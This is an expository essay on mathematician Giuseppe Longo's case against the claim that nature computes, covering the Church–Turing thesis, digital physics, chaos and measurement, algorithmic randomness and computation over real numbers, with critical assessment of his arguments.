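# Giuseppe Longo's case against the universe as a computer

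## The claim that nature computes, and what Longo denies

Giuseppe Longo is an Italian mathematician and computer scientist who argues that natural processes are not computations. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2023), he took his degree at Pisa in 1971 with a thesis on the complexity of computing functions, taught logic and computer science there, and in 1990 joined the CNRS, the French national research organisation, at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. He has spent much of his career on the theory of computation and admires it, but he rejects the idea that the universe is a computer, or the weaker idea that everything in it computes.

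The idea that nature computes covers several claims, some much stronger than others, and people who defend a weak one sometimes think they have supported a strong one. All of these claims use the notion of computation that Alan Turing defined in 1936.

### Turing's machine and the Church–Turing thesis

Turing, an English mathematician, wanted an exact account of what a person does when calculating by rule. He pictured someone working on squared paper, like a child's arithmetic book, who at any moment sees one symbol and is in one of a finite number of states of mind. A Turing machine reduces this picture to a tape of squares, a head that rests on one square, and a finite table of rules. The symbol under the head and the machine's current state determine which rule applies, and the rule specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Three rules are enough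 to add one to a binary number. The machine starts at the rightmost digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left; if it reads a 0, it writes 1 and stops; if it reads a blank, it writes 1 and stops. These rules turn 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

A table of rules is a string of symbols, so Turing could describe one universal machine that reads the table of any other machine and follows its rules. Programmable computers work on this principle. Turing also proved that no such machine can answer certain well-defined questions. The best known, in a later formulation, is whether a given program will ever stop. In the open letter *Da Giuseppe Longo ad Alan Turing*, Longo (2021) insists that Turing and his contemporaries invented their formal machines in order to prove that mechanical calculation has limits.

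Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church, Stephen Kleene and Emil Post worked with other definitions of calculation in those years. Their definitions look very different from Turing's, but all of them define the same functions, now called the computable functions. This agreement is a large part of the evidence for the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following rules. Nobody can prove the thesis outright, because "following rules" is an everyday notion and a proof needs a definition. The thesis is about what people can calculate with whole numbers by following rules, so applying it to rivers or planets requires a further claim.

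### Three claims about nature

Digital physics, the most specific of the further claims, holds that the universe is at bottom discrete and evolves as a digital computer does. Konrad Zuse, a German engineer who built some of the first computers, proposed it in the 1960s, and the American computer scientist Edward Fredkin developed it independently. The survey *Fundamental Physics and Computation* states their shared thesis as the claim that the universe is a cellular automaton. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, in which a fixed rule sets every cell's next state from the present states of its neighbours. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin connects his own work on program size with digital physics. His *Epistemology as Information Theory* (2005) describes Fredkin and Stephen Wolfram as trying to view the world as a giant computer. Wolfram, a physicist who also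 runs a software company, is the best-known living advocate of digital physics. In *Computation All the Way Down*, he asks what the "lowest level machine code" of the universe might be.

Part of the motive is discomfort with the continuum, the gapless number line that most of physics uses to describe space and time. Richard Feynman disliked that, under the accepted laws, a digital computer would need infinitely many steps to work out exactly what happens in a tiny region of space. In a passage that *Fundamental Physics and Computation* quotes, he says he often supposed that the laws would turn out to be simple, like a chequer board.

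Pancomputationalism is the broader and vaguer view that every physical process is a computation. It does not depend on whether space is discrete.

The physical Church–Turing thesis extends the original thesis from human computation to physical systems, and it has a modest and a bold form. According to the modest form, no physical device usable for computing can compute more than a Turing machine can. According to the bold form, a Turing machine can reproduce every physical process, whether or not anyone could use that process to compute.

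Digital physics implies most of the other claims. If the world is a grid with a computable rule and a computable starting pattern, a Turing machine could simulate it, however slowly, and the bold thesis follows. The starting pattern must be computable because an infinite grid could begin in an arrangement that no program generates. Pancomputationalism also follows, provided that a part of a computation counts as a computation. The bold thesis implies the modest one, because a computing device is a physical process like any other.

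The reverse implications do not hold. Suppose a planet moves through perfectly continuous space and a machine can calculate its position at any moment to any requested precision. The bold thesis is then true of the planet, but digital physics is false of it. It also doesn't follow that the planet computes, because a machine can reproduce an orbit without the orbit being a calculation. The modest thesis could hold in a world where the bold one fails. Some natural process might follow a course that no program generates and still be useless as a calculator, because nobody could set its input exactly or read its output reliably. Pancomputationalism implies the bold thesis only if "computation" means what Turing meant. Someone who also counts the sloshing of a fluid as analogue computation can accept pancomputationalism without accepting the bold thesis.

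### The case for a computing universe

Scientists routinely simulate the equations of physics on digital computers, accurately enough to forecast weather and design aircraft. The equations themselves also look suited to computing. Longo (2012), in *Incomputability in Physics and Biology*, grants that physicists build them from sums, products, derivatives and integrals, which are all computable operations, and that nobody uses an uncomputable number as a coefficient. This is evidence for something like the bold thesis, at the precision scientists have tried, but it is weak evidence for digital physics because most of the equations that scientists successfully simulate describe a continuum.

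Engineers have built computers from gears, relays, valves and transistors, and none has computed a function that a Turing machine cannot. Longo does not contest this either. Longo (2019), in *Information at the Threshold of Interpretation*, accepts that artificial neural networks, whose mathematics is continuous, do no better than a Turing machine as functions on whole numbers. This record is good evidence for the modest thesis, but whether it is also evidence about processes that nobody uses as computers is a separate question.

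Experiments with very simple programs offer a different kind of support. In one family of these programs, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can show eight patterns, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Under the rule Wolfram numbered 30, a cell turns black if either its left neighbour is black or at least one of the other two cells (itself and its right neighbour) is black, but not both. Starting from a single black cell and writing black as 1, the next rows read 111, 11001 and 1101111. After a few hundred rows, the middle of the pattern looks random. Rule 110 produces even richer behaviour. Matthew Cook, who worked for Wolfram, proved that a row following it can simulate a universal Turing machine. In *Twenty Years Later*, Wolfram (2022) recalls the discovery that tiny programs can produce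 immensely complex behaviour as the start of his whole project. The discovery answers the old objection that the world is too intricate to come from a short program, but leaves open whether it does come from one.

Wolfram drew a much larger conclusion, the principle of computational equivalence. He begins the chapter *The Principle of Computational Equivalence* in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) with the idea that all processes, human or natural, "can be viewed as computations". His principle is that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are computations of equivalent sophistication. On this view, computational sophistication has an upper limit, which Turing machines, cellular automata and nearly everything complicated in nature reach.

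The upper limit is the physical Church–Turing thesis again, and the record of machines supports it here too. The rest of the principle has less support. Rule 110 is proof that some very simple systems are universal, but it doesn't show that "almost all" are, and it is even weaker evidence about turbulent water. The phrase "can be viewed as" is also quite vague. Anyone who views a river as computing its own future needs to say what kind of process could not be viewed that way. Wolfram accepts that the principle, taken as a law of nature, might turn out to disagree with observation.

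Longo also has a more technical objection to a related idea, computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible in Wolfram's sense if one must run every step to learn the outcome. Longo objects that this property is not well defined for two-dimensional automata. It depends on the scale of description. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that an automaton that is unpredictable cell by cell can become predictable when one groups the cells into blocks and follows only the blocks. Parallel processing can also shorten the run. The objection weakens the claim that irreducibility is an intrinsic feature of natural systems, but it does not affect the existence of universal automata.

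### What Longo holds

Longo accepts the original Church–Turing thesis and calls it extremely robust for whole numbers and formal rules. He rejects digital physics and pancomputationalism. His attitude to the physical version of the thesis is closer to impatience, and in a footnote he calls it a "red-herring". He argues that a physical system forced to take a digital input and return a digital output will of course compute no more than a Turing machine, and that this shows nothing about what else the system does.

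Longo's own position starts from measurement. Physicists can only access the world by measuring it, and a classical measurement gives a range of values, never an exact number. A digital machine, by contrast, has exact access to its own data. Longo thinks this distinguishes it from nearly everything else in nature, and that people who call the universe a big digital computer fail to see how strange and original an invention the computer is. A computer can repeat a process perfectly on demand, whereas a double pendulum released twice from the same position, as far as anyone can measure, soon follows two different paths.

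On Longo's account, the laws of physics are human constructions. He remarks that he has never seen the complete table of the laws of nature, so he cannot say whether those laws are computable; he can only study the equations people have written. But he thinks the world constrains our theories without determining their form. In *Réponse*, an earlier reply in French to commentators, he writes that causal links belong to the human organisation of phenomena, and that we posit them after a "friction" with regularities in reality, which in turn channel our thinking.

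Longo criticizes digital physics without claiming that the world is continuous. He writes that the success of continuous mathematics since Newton and Leibniz implies only that people have understood much of physics better by using it. He does not regard even the standard number line as the final account of the continuum.

The most unusual part of Longo's position is historical. He writes that "Computing is not in the World"; it is an invention that descends from written language. An alphabet breaks the continuous sound of speech into a small set of separate signs that mean nothing individually. Gödel later coded formulas as numbers, and Turing described a machine that rewrites signs by rule. Longo tells this history most fully in *L'empire numérique* (2025), written with the philosopher Jean Lassègue, and summarises it in *The dialectic between nature and culture*, a 2026 paper in *Theory,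 Culture & Society*. The paper contrasts the Greek alphabet with scripts that write mainly consonants. Readers of such a script have to work out from context whether *ktb* stands for "book", "library" or "librarian". The Greeks added enough vowels to remove the ambiguity, so people could read aloud correctly without understanding a word. A computer program goes further in separating the handling of signs from their meaning. The rule *aa → ab* turns *aacd* into *abcd*, and applying it only requires matching one string and replacing it with another.

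This is suggestive as an account of how Europeans came to build computers. Longo writes that only the heirs of the Greek alphabet invented a machine that rewrites signs without regard to meaning, and that the Chinese "computer" was the abacus, which he calls a geometric machine. But calculation by rule did not need an alphabet. In the same paper he describes how Liu Hui, a third-century Chinese mathematician, approximated the circumference of a circle with inner and outer polygons and stopped when the difference was too small to see. That is a step-by-step procedure with a halting condition, from a culture without an alphabet. Nor does the origin of a concept settle what it applies to. People invented the concept of a prime number, but cicadas with life cycles of 13 and 17 years emerged at prime intervals before anyone could count the years.

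### From unnamed "computationalists" to Pearl and Valiant

Between 2009 and 2012 Longo was mainly concerned with unpredictability. He compared Henri Poincaré's work on three bodies under gravity with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, treating both as proofs that a formal description can fail to give the answers people expected from it. In the 2012 paper he argues against "computationalists" without naming any. In his letter to Turing, which he dated July 2015, he criticises Wolfram by name for holding that the whole universe is a big Turing machine. The letter appeared in English in 2019, and Longo and Nocek (2025) reprint it in *The Organism Is a Theory*. In *Actualité de Turing*, Longo and Lassègue (2020) argue that computation is not a universal model of what exists.

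Longo again criticizes Wolfram in the 2019 chapter, concluding that "nature does not compute" if the word keeps its strict meaning of rewriting signs and computing functions on whole numbers. The chapter reports no exchange between the two men. It also doesn't name Seth Lloyd or David Deutsch, physicists who defend quantum versions of the claim, so it is not a direct reply to them.

By 2026 Longo was also connecting the computational view of nature with the power of the large technology companies and with AI as a means of social control. His new opponents were Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal inference, and Leslie Valiant, a founder of the theory of machine learning. Both hold the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. According to Longo, they say that a stone falls because it is "programmed to fall", and so replace two thousand years of physics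 with a list of instructions.

Longo is thinking of physics as the study of symmetry. In 1918 Emmy Noether proved that conservation laws correspond to continuous symmetries in the equations. Energy, for example, is conserved because the laws are the same at every moment. A physicist who explains a fall in this way cites a principle that holds for all motions. Longo says that a program, unlike an equation, prescribes as well as describes. To show a falling stone on a screen, a programmer writes instructions for when each pixel changes colour.

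Longo documents his charge against Pearl and Valiant badly. He cites a book by each but gives no page for the claim about the stone, and the 2019 chapter attributes almost the same phrase to Wolfram. In the sentence quoted there, Wolfram makes the milder claim that we can "imagine a universe" that operates like a Turing machine. In the only line of Pearl's that Longo quotes, from a 2000 article, Pearl compares his model of causation to Laplace's conception of nature and allows that quantum phenomena may be an exception. In Pearl's model, the value of each variable is a function of its causes and of unobserved background factors. The model is therefore deterministic, and its uncertainty comes from ignorance of those factors. It requires neither discrete values nor computable functions, and Newton's continuous mechanics would satisfy it. Pearl does want algorithms for causal reasoning, but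 the reasoner carries them out, not the stone.

Valiant is a better target for Longo's criticism. His *Probably Approximately Correct* (2013) has "Nature's Algorithms" in its subtitle, and he coined the word "ecorithm" (which Longo's paper spells "echo-rhythm") for an algorithm that learns by interacting with an environment its designer did not know. He treats evolution as this kind of learning. Longo has long opposed the picture of organisms as programs, so he does disagree with Valiant, but their disagreement is about living things and minds and gives little support to the story about the stone.

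### Can facts about knowledge refute a claim about nature?

Longo's premises concern how people measure, what they write, and where their notion of computing came from, but his conclusion is about nature. A defender of digital physics can therefore accept every premise and deny that the conclusion follows.

Suppose the universe were a cellular automaton with cells far too small for any instrument to detect, roughly as in Wolfram's network model of space. Its physicists, themselves patterns of cells, would still get ranges of values from their measurements. They would find the continuum the best tool for describing motion, and they might well invent the alphabet and then the computer. Everything Longo says about knowledge would be true in that universe, even though it would be a computer. The argument from access therefore cannot refute digital physics.

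Longo could answer that talk of the world apart from all possible access to it is empty. He himself writes that symmetries "are not in the world" and that they allow us to organise it. This answer would rule out the hidden automaton, but it would also undermine his own claim. If nobody can say what the world is like in itself, nobody can say what it lacks, so he would have to give up "computing is not in the world" along with "the world is a computer". He could also appeal to the meaning of the word. If computing is by definition the rewriting of signs in a notation that someone devised, rivers do not compute. This should trouble pancomputationalists, who rely on the ordinary meaning of the word, but it does not affect the bold physical thesis, whose defenders say only that a Turing machine could reproduce the river.

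The argument works much better as a reply to the inference from "we can simulate this" to "this is a computation". People do make that inference, and Longo is right that it is unjustified. A successful digital model no more shows that nature is digital than a successful differential equation shows that it is continuous. Longo applies the point about continuity to his own side, which many critics of digital physics fail to do.

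The physicist James Crutchfield, in a 1994 article that Longo quotes, starts from the same limits of measurement and reaches the opposite view. He argues that because instruments are imperfect, an observer can only ever have a series of discrete readings, and the theory of computation analyses such strings of discrete symbols. Longo replies that a reading stands for an interval, and that an undetected difference within the interval can decide what happens next. This reply shifts the subject from the observer to the process. He uses the same point against people who think that a process beyond Turing's machines would have to compute an uncomputable function. He answers that most physical processes do not define a function at all, because the same measured input does not always lead to the same measured output.

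## Measurement, chaos and exact repetition

Longo claims that most physical processes define no function. A function pairs each input with exactly one output, and the words "computable" and "uncomputable" apply to functions. Anyone who asks whether a physical process is computable therefore has to find a function in it first.

### Looking for a function in a pendulum

In the 2012 paper, Longo describes what the search would involve. An experimenter picks a starting time, measures the system and writes down a rational number x to represent the measurement interval. The process runs until an agreed later time, when the experimenter measures again and writes down y. If the process computes a function f with f(x) = y, every run that starts at x must end at y.

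A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, fails this test. An experimenter who restarts it at x can only return it to somewhere within the interval that x stands for. Thermal motion is enough to change where in the interval it starts, the pendulum's motion magnifies the difference, and the second run ends at a different measured value. The same input then has two outputs, so there is no function f that could be computable or uncomputable.

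Using whole intervals as inputs and outputs gives a function that soon becomes useless for prediction. Longo argues that chaotic motion stretches an interval exponentially and also shuffles it, so that its end points may land in the middle. Before long the output interval covers nearly everything the double pendulum can do. Probabilities work better. If the experimenter releases the pendulum from x thousands of times under the same conditions, the frequencies of the different results settle down. Pairing x with those frequencies gives a proper function, which a computer can often estimate, though it gives only the odds of each result. Longo (2009), in *Randomness and Determination, from Physics and Computing towards Biology*, accepts that one can study dice either through statistics or through their equations of motion.

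### How long a prediction lasts

Whether the pendulum defines a function also depends on how long it runs. In a chaotic system, a small error d grows at first roughly as d·exp(λt), where λ is the rate of growth, so the error reaches size D at time t = ln(D/d)/λ. If λ is 1 per second and d is one millionth of D, the error reaches D after 13.8 seconds. An instrument a thousand times more precise adds only 6.9 seconds. Predicting a full minute would require a d of about 10⁻²⁶ times D. If D is a metre, that is roughly a hundred billion times smaller than an atomic nucleus.

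The same formula also limits Longo's claim. With the original instrument, the error after ten seconds is only about 2 per cent of D. If that precision is enough, the pendulum defines a function for ten seconds, but it stops doing so before twenty. Longo writes that a fluctuation changes the observed result even over a very short time, which is too strong. Repeatability also depends on what one measures. In *Laplace, Turing et la géométrie impossible du "jeu de l'imitation"* (2002), Longo points out that the expansion of a gas is irreversible but repeatable as a whole. The path of a single molecule, however, never repeats.

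Pierre-Simon Laplace thought that a mind with complete knowledge of the present could calculate the whole future, but he knew that human measurements are approximate. According to Longo, his mistake was to assume that small disturbances have small consequences. Around 1890 Poincaré found that the equations for three bodies under gravity contradict this. Some paths approach an unstable repeating motion and others leave it. If the two families cross once, they cross infinitely often, and in the resulting tangle neighbouring paths soon separate. Poincaré learned from the equations alone that exact laws can fix a future that nobody can predict, which is what Longo means by deterministic unpredictability.

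In 1989 the French astronomer Jacques Laskar quantified this for the solar system. He computed the planets' orbits over 200 million years and found that errors grow about tenfold every 10 million years. At that rate, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today becomes 150 metres after 10 million years and 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years.

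Longo's versions of these figures vary. In 2009 he cites Laskar for the claim that nobody can predict whether the Earth will still be on a "viable" orbit in 100 million years. That is the right limit for predicting the Earth's position on its orbit, but in nearly all of Laskar's later simulations the orbit itself lasts for billions of years. *Computations and Natural Sciences* (2014), an interview with the mathematician Cristian Calude, puts the limit of prediction at one million years for the solar system and "one hundred years" for the Earth alone. Both figures are too low, because in Laskar's calculations errors grow by only about a quarter over a million years and hardly at all over a century. The second figure is probably a slip for a hundred million. With the correct numbers the solar system is still chaotic, but throughout human history it has behaved like a process that defines a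 function.

### Turing's machine and Laplace's universe

Turing (1950) himself contrasted such systems with computers. He defined discrete-state machines as those that move by sudden jumps from one definite state to another. His example was a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone holds it with a lever. A small table listing the next position for each present position and lever setting describes the machine completely. Anyone who has the table and knows the lever settings can predict the machine for as long as they like. He called this "reminiscent of Laplace's view" (Longo shortens it to "Laplacian") but closer to being practical. In the universe as a whole, Turing wrote, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Nothing like this happens in a discrete-state machine. Longo and Lassègue suggest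 that the "butterfly effect", which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made famous from the 1960s on, should be called the "electron effect".

A computer keeps this property even when it simulates chaos. One of Longo's examples is the logistic map, in which each number x gives the next one by the rule 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, the next values are 0.84, 0.5376 and about 0.9943. On average an error doubles at every step, so an error of one millionth becomes about as large as the values themselves after about twenty steps. But a program restarted from exactly 0.3 makes the same rounding errors and produces exactly the same numbers. Longo says that such a restart "makes no physical sense", though he thinks it very useful. A meteorologist can rerun the same simulated storm as often as needed to see how it develops.

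Longo also objects to Turing's claim that, even for real machines, reasonably accurate knowledge of the state at one moment gives reasonably accurate knowledge at any later one. In the 2002 paper he argues that this is false of a computer running the logistic map, because someone who knows the stored number only approximately will soon have no idea what comes next. That is true, but Turing may have meant approximate knowledge of the machine's physical parts. An observer who knows the angle of the clicking wheel to within a few degrees knows which of the three positions it is in, and from then on knows its state exactly. On this reading Turing was right, and his remark explains why computers can repeat themselves, since their parts remove small physical errors before these can grow.

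Turing also cautioned that "strictly speaking there are no such machines." He said that everything really moves continuously, but that it is convenient to ignore the positions in between. Engineers therefore achieve exact repetition by making a device insensitive to small differences. Longo would agree that this is an achievement, and he mentions that a cosmic ray can occasionally spoil it. In that case, computers and pendulums differ in stability, and we cannot infer from this difference whether the underlying world is discrete or continuous.

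### The imitation game with a pendulum

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and woman and tries to tell which is which. Turing then asks what happens when a machine takes the man's place. Longo's version compares a computer with a physical system instead of a person, such as a double pendulum or a turbulent river, and the interrogator receives only numbers. One run may not be enough to tell the two apart, because their paths differ but both are realistic. The interrogator then asks for a second run from the same starting values, say 3 and 7. The computer repeats its path exactly. The pendulum can only start near 3 and 7, so it sooner or later takes a different path, and a turbulent river does so almost at once.

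The programmer can respond by making the computer vary its second run at random. Turing had considered using randomness in this way. He also remarked that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, since basing its choices on the digits of π would have a similar effect. Longo calls this "cheating the observer" because he distinguishes between imitating a process and modelling it, a distinction he finds in Turing's own work. In 1952 Turing published a theory of how patterns form in embryos, with equations for chemicals that react with one another and diffuse through tissue. A uniform mixture can be unstable, so a fluctuation too small to observe may grow into a visible pattern. Longo and Lassègue stress that a model like this proposes a cause and could turn out to be false, while a player in the imitation game only has to fool the interrogator. For Longo, a computer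 with an added random number generator only imitates the pendulum, because the pendulum's equations contain no such generator.

Longo also tries to show that the interrogator could detect the trick. This is difficult with dice or lottery draws, which are so unstable that no known method can distinguish their results from a random sequence. With a moderately unstable system, a mathematician can sometimes work out the law from the readings and notice that the computer has changed it. Longo admits that this too may fail, so he turns to turbulence. Vortices in a turbulent fluid last much longer than purely statistical theories predict, and random changes in the middle of a simulation may break one up in a way that no real fluid would. He bases this claim on old experience with numerical methods and offers it as a thesis, without proof.

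A better option for the programmer is to leave the equations alone and vary only the starting values within the measurement interval. Each run is then an ordinary solution of the equations, with its vortices intact. Longo mentions this possibility, but his argument from turbulence deals only with changes during the calculation. Weather services do much the same as this programmer every day, running one model dozens of times from slightly different starting states because they do not know the exact one. This hardly seems like cheating, since the varied starting values represent the same uncertainty that Longo insists on, and the real pendulum's variation also comes from small differences at the start. Longo is still right that a computer repeats itself unless someone arranges otherwise, but this doesn't show that a computer cannot reproduce a pendulum's range of behavior.

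### Chaos and algorithmic randomness

Longo has also looked for a mathematical link between unpredictability in physics and undecidability in logic. The two are not obviously related, because a pendulum becomes unpredictable within seconds, whereas algorithmic randomness is a property of infinite sequences. The standard definition of algorithmic randomness comes from the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf. A test is a computable list of shrinking sets of sequences U₁, U₂, U₃, …, where Uₙ has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every set in the list, and it is random if it fails no test. No program can generate a random sequence of 0s and 1s, because any sequence a program generates fails the test in which Uₙ contains all the sequences that share its first n digits.

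For chaotic systems the corresponding idea is typicality, which comes from the American mathematician George Birkhoff. Let T be the rule that moves a system forward by one step, and let μ be the measure that gives the probability of each region of the system's space. A starting point x is typical if, for every continuous quantity f that one could observe, the average of f along the path approaches its average over the whole space:

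(1/n)·[f(x) + f(T(x)) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹(x))] → ∫ f dμ as n grows.

In 2009 Peter Gács, Mathieu Hoyrup and Cristóbal Rojas proved that a point is random exactly when it is typical for every mixing computable system on its space. A system is mixing if, in the long run, it spreads any region evenly over the whole space, and computable if programs can approximate both its rule and its probabilities. The theorem uses Claus Schnorr's definition of randomness, which is slightly weaker than Martin-Löf's because the probabilities of the test sets must themselves be computable. Longo and Stefano Galatolo supervised the theses of Hoyrup and Rojas, and Longo regards the result as the link he was looking for between randomness and dynamics.

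The word "every" in the theorem matters because a single chaotic system can follow a computable path whose long-run averages look perfectly random. One example starts from the decimal 0.123456789101112…, made by writing the whole numbers one after another, and repeatedly applies the rule "multiply by ten and drop the whole-number part". This rule is chaotic and mixing, and the starting point is typical for it because every block of digits turns up as often as it would by chance. But a very short program can print those digits, so the path is computable.

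Longo concludes that computable processes correspond only to predictable ones, "a few rare processes in Nature", but this goes further than the theorem. The theorem classifies the points of a mathematical space by how they behave under all mixing systems over infinite time, whereas a real pendulum eventually stops. The theorem does support the claim that if a pendulum's starting position were an exact real number chosen at random from a continuous range, then with probability one no program could generate its digits.

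### Unpredictable and uncomputable

A chaotic equation can have a computable solution. Suppose a pendulum starts from an exact, computable position and obeys its equations perfectly. If λ is 1 per second, errors grow tenfold every 2.3 seconds, so a program needs one more digit of the starting position for every 2.3 seconds of motion, or about 26 more for a minute. It must also do its arithmetic to matching precision. Chaos makes the calculation longer, but a Turing machine has as much tape as it needs, so it can give the position at any time to any requested precision.

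Longo agrees that one can compute such a solution, but he says that the actual pendulum does not follow it, because a fluctuation too small to measure sends it elsewhere. This is a good reason to doubt predictions, but the bold physical thesis is only that some Turing machine reproduces the process, whether or not anyone could know which one. Longo writes that a computable physical process is "by definition, deterministic and predictable", because one can write the program and run it in advance. But one can do this only with the right starting digits, and the right program can exist even if nobody can identify it. If someone records a finite run to a finite number of digits, some program always reproduces the record, even if only by printing it. A failed prediction of such a run therefore cannot refute the bold thesis, but for the same reason the thesis has very little content for finite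 records.

The pendulum doesn't threaten the modest thesis, because nobody can calculate with a device that gives different outputs for the same input. Longo also considers processes that do define a function, which must be insensitive to differences too small to measure. For such a process, one could divide the accessible world into small cubes and, if that world is finite, list the output cube for each input cube. Longo says this list is already a program, and the only good question left is whether a shorter program would do. If he is right, the modest thesis is trivially true of such processes.

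Pancomputationalists can't use the list either. Fresco and Staines (2014), in *A revised attack on computational ontology*, distinguish what is computable from what is computational. A function can be computable merely because a look-up table gives its values, but a process is computational only if it carries out an algorithm.

### Repetition inside a discrete universe

Even if the universe is a discrete-state machine, as digital physics holds, a pendulum inside it might not repeat itself as a program does. A program repeats only when someone restores its entire state, and nobody inside the universe could restore the state of the universe. By the second release, the air molecules around the pendulum have moved, the clock shows a later time, and the experimenter remembers the first run. Even a difference of one cell can matter. Under rule 30, if two rows differ in just one cell, the rows that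 follow them always differ in the cell to its right, so the difference travels one cell further right at every step and never dies out. A pendulum made of cells that obeyed a rule like this could fail to repeat its swing even though the universe was deterministic.

Computers in such a universe could still repeat themselves, because engineers would count many slightly different arrangements of cells as the same state. Its inhabitants would see reliable computers and unreliable pendulums, as we do. Failed repetition in a laboratory is therefore no evidence against digital physics. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues from an observer in a similar position that "digital" and "analogue" describe our models, not reality. Fresco and Staines reply that the observer's position shows at best that we cannot know whether reality is digital or analogue.

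Unpredictability doesn't separate a discrete universe from a continuous one either, because some discrete rules seem to be irreducible in Wolfram's sense, with no shortcut to the outcome. Even with the starting row of rule 30 known exactly, the only known way to find the colour of the middle cell in the thousandth row is to work through the rows before it, though nobody has proved that a quicker way is impossible. Chaos is a different obstacle, because a chaotic system can have a shortcut and still require a very precise starting value. In the logistic map, for example, if the first value is sin²θ, the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ). One can use this formula to calculate the thousandth value directly, provided one knows θ to some 300 extra digits.

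In the 2002 paper, Longo, like Turing, treats the unpredictability of a long program as merely practical, because anyone who has run it once can predict every later run. That is right for someone outside the machine. Inhabitants of an irreducible universe, however, would have no earlier run to consult and could not build a computer that ran ahead of the whole universe. They might still predict the broad features of what happens, but the finer details would be as hard for them to predict as the motion of a double pendulum is for us.

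## Computation on whole numbers and on the continuum

In his argument from dimension, which does not rely on chaos, Longo points out that computation on whole numbers does not depend on how many dimensions a space has, while physics does. He adds that when mathematicians extend the theory of computation to the continuum, it loses the agreement between different models of computation and the universal machine, two of its central results.

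### Coding a plane on a line

Georg Cantor's method codes any pair of whole numbers (x, y) as the single whole number (x + y)(x + y + 1)/2 + y, counting through the points of a grid diagonal by diagonal. The pair (2, 3) becomes 18. To decode 18, one finds the largest number of the form n(n + 1)/2 that does not exceed it, which is 15, with n = 5. So x + y is 5, y is 18 − 15 = 3, and x is 2. Every whole number codes exactly one pair, so a program that handles single numbers can also handle pairs, triples and longer lists. In *Some Topologies for Computations* (2003), Longo points out that Turing machines compute the same functions whether their tape is a line, a plane or a space of more dimensions.

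The code does not preserve distance. The neighbours of (2, 3) at (3, 3) and (2, 4) are coded as 24 and 25, while the adjacent numbers 20 and 21 stand for (0, 5) and (6, 0), which are far apart. This does no harm with whole numbers, which can be known exactly. But a physicist who knows a position only to within a measurement interval needs nearby points to stay nearby.

No coding of a plane on a line can be continuous in both directions. Removing a point splits a line into two pieces but leaves a plane in one piece, and a continuous map with a continuous inverse would preserve the number of pieces. In 1911 L. E. J. Brouwer proved the same for any two spaces of different dimension. Cantor had matched the points of a plane one to one with those of a line, but his matching was not continuous. Giuseppe Peano's curve fills a square continuously, but it passes through some points more than once.

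Physicists measure intervals, intervals define which points are close, and closeness fixes the dimension of the space. Longo calls this one of the most beautiful correspondences between mathematics and physics. He "would not give a penny" for a physical theory whose processes take place only on discrete spaces.

He also mixes up two meanings of "dimension", the units of a quantity and the number of coordinates. His topological argument applies only to the number of coordinates, but one of his examples is that physicists must not confuse energy with force, or with the square of energy. These quantities differ in their units, and each varies along a single line. Squaring a positive energy is continuous and reversible, so an energy and its square are topologically equivalent.

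### Do the models still agree?

Models of computation on real numbers differ. In computable analysis, which goes back to Turing, an ordinary Turing machine works on rational approximations. A function f is computable if a program can produce f(x) to any requested precision from good enough approximations of x. In 1989, Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Steve Smale proposed a different model, in which a machine stores exact real numbers and can add, multiply or compare two of them in one step.

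With one comparison, a Blum–Shub–Smale machine can compute the function that is 1 when x is greater than 0 and 0 otherwise. No program can compute it in computable analysis, because when x is 0, no approximation rules out that x is slightly positive. Dowek (2023), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and non deterministic computation over the real numbers*, notes that every function computable in this sense is continuous. Conversely, the square root is computable in computable analysis because a program can approximate it to any precision, but a Blum–Shub–Smale machine cannot produce it exactly with finitely many ordinary arithmetic operations.

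Much of the agreement returns if we exclude this machine. Claude Shannon's 1941 model of the analog computer describes a machine whose rotating parts solve differential equations. Olivier Bournez and colleagues proved in 2006 and 2007 that, on closed, bounded intervals, this model computes the same functions as computable analysis if it may approach its answer gradually. This result resembles the agreement between the definitions of the 1930s. In *La thèse de Church-Turing. Autres Modèles de Calculs*, Bournez still doubts that all the continuous models share an underlying concept the way the discrete ones do. Longo also mentions such work but replies that the full equivalence is gone.

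Longo's account of measurement is a good reason to set the Blum–Shub–Smale machine aside, at least in physics, since nobody can measure whether a quantity is exactly zero. Dowek leaves the machine out of his discussion of the laws of nature. He connects computable analysis with the idea that no physical process can distinguish two sufficiently close magnitudes in a finite time, which Longo would be unlikely to deny. For physics, then, the models differ much less than Longo's list of them suggests.

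Dowek also found a difference that is harder to remove. Suppose a law allows several outcomes y for the same input x. On whole numbers, a program can list the possible outcomes if and only if another program can confirm that a given outcome is possible. On real numbers this equivalence fails. If x can become either x or x + 1, a program can list both, but no program can confirm that a given y equals x exactly. Dowek concludes that the definition based on listing is the right one for laws that allow for chance. This supports Longo's view that the continuum changes the theory of computation, but physicists still have a workable definition.

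### The universal machine

A universal machine takes a program and its data together. In computation on whole numbers, Cantor's method can combine the two into one input. Longo argues that computation over the continuum can have no universal machine, because no continuous and computable coding turns two real numbers into one.

This doesn't follow. Blum, Shub and Smale constructed universal machines over the real numbers in their 1989 paper. These machines accept finite lists of any length, so the input can contain both the numbers that describe the program and the data.

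Computable analysis also has a universal machine. A real number enters this machine as an endless stream of symbols, and one can merge two streams by taking symbols from each in turn. With decimals, 0.5000… and 0.3000… merge into 0.530000…. This coding is continuous and reversible, because the first twenty digits of the merged stream contain the first ten of each original. It does not conflict with Brouwer's theorem, because it codes streams rather than numbers, and some numbers have two decimal streams. For example, 0.5 is also 0.4999…, which merges with 0.3000… to give 0.439090… instead of 0.53. The universal machine needs only the coding of streams.

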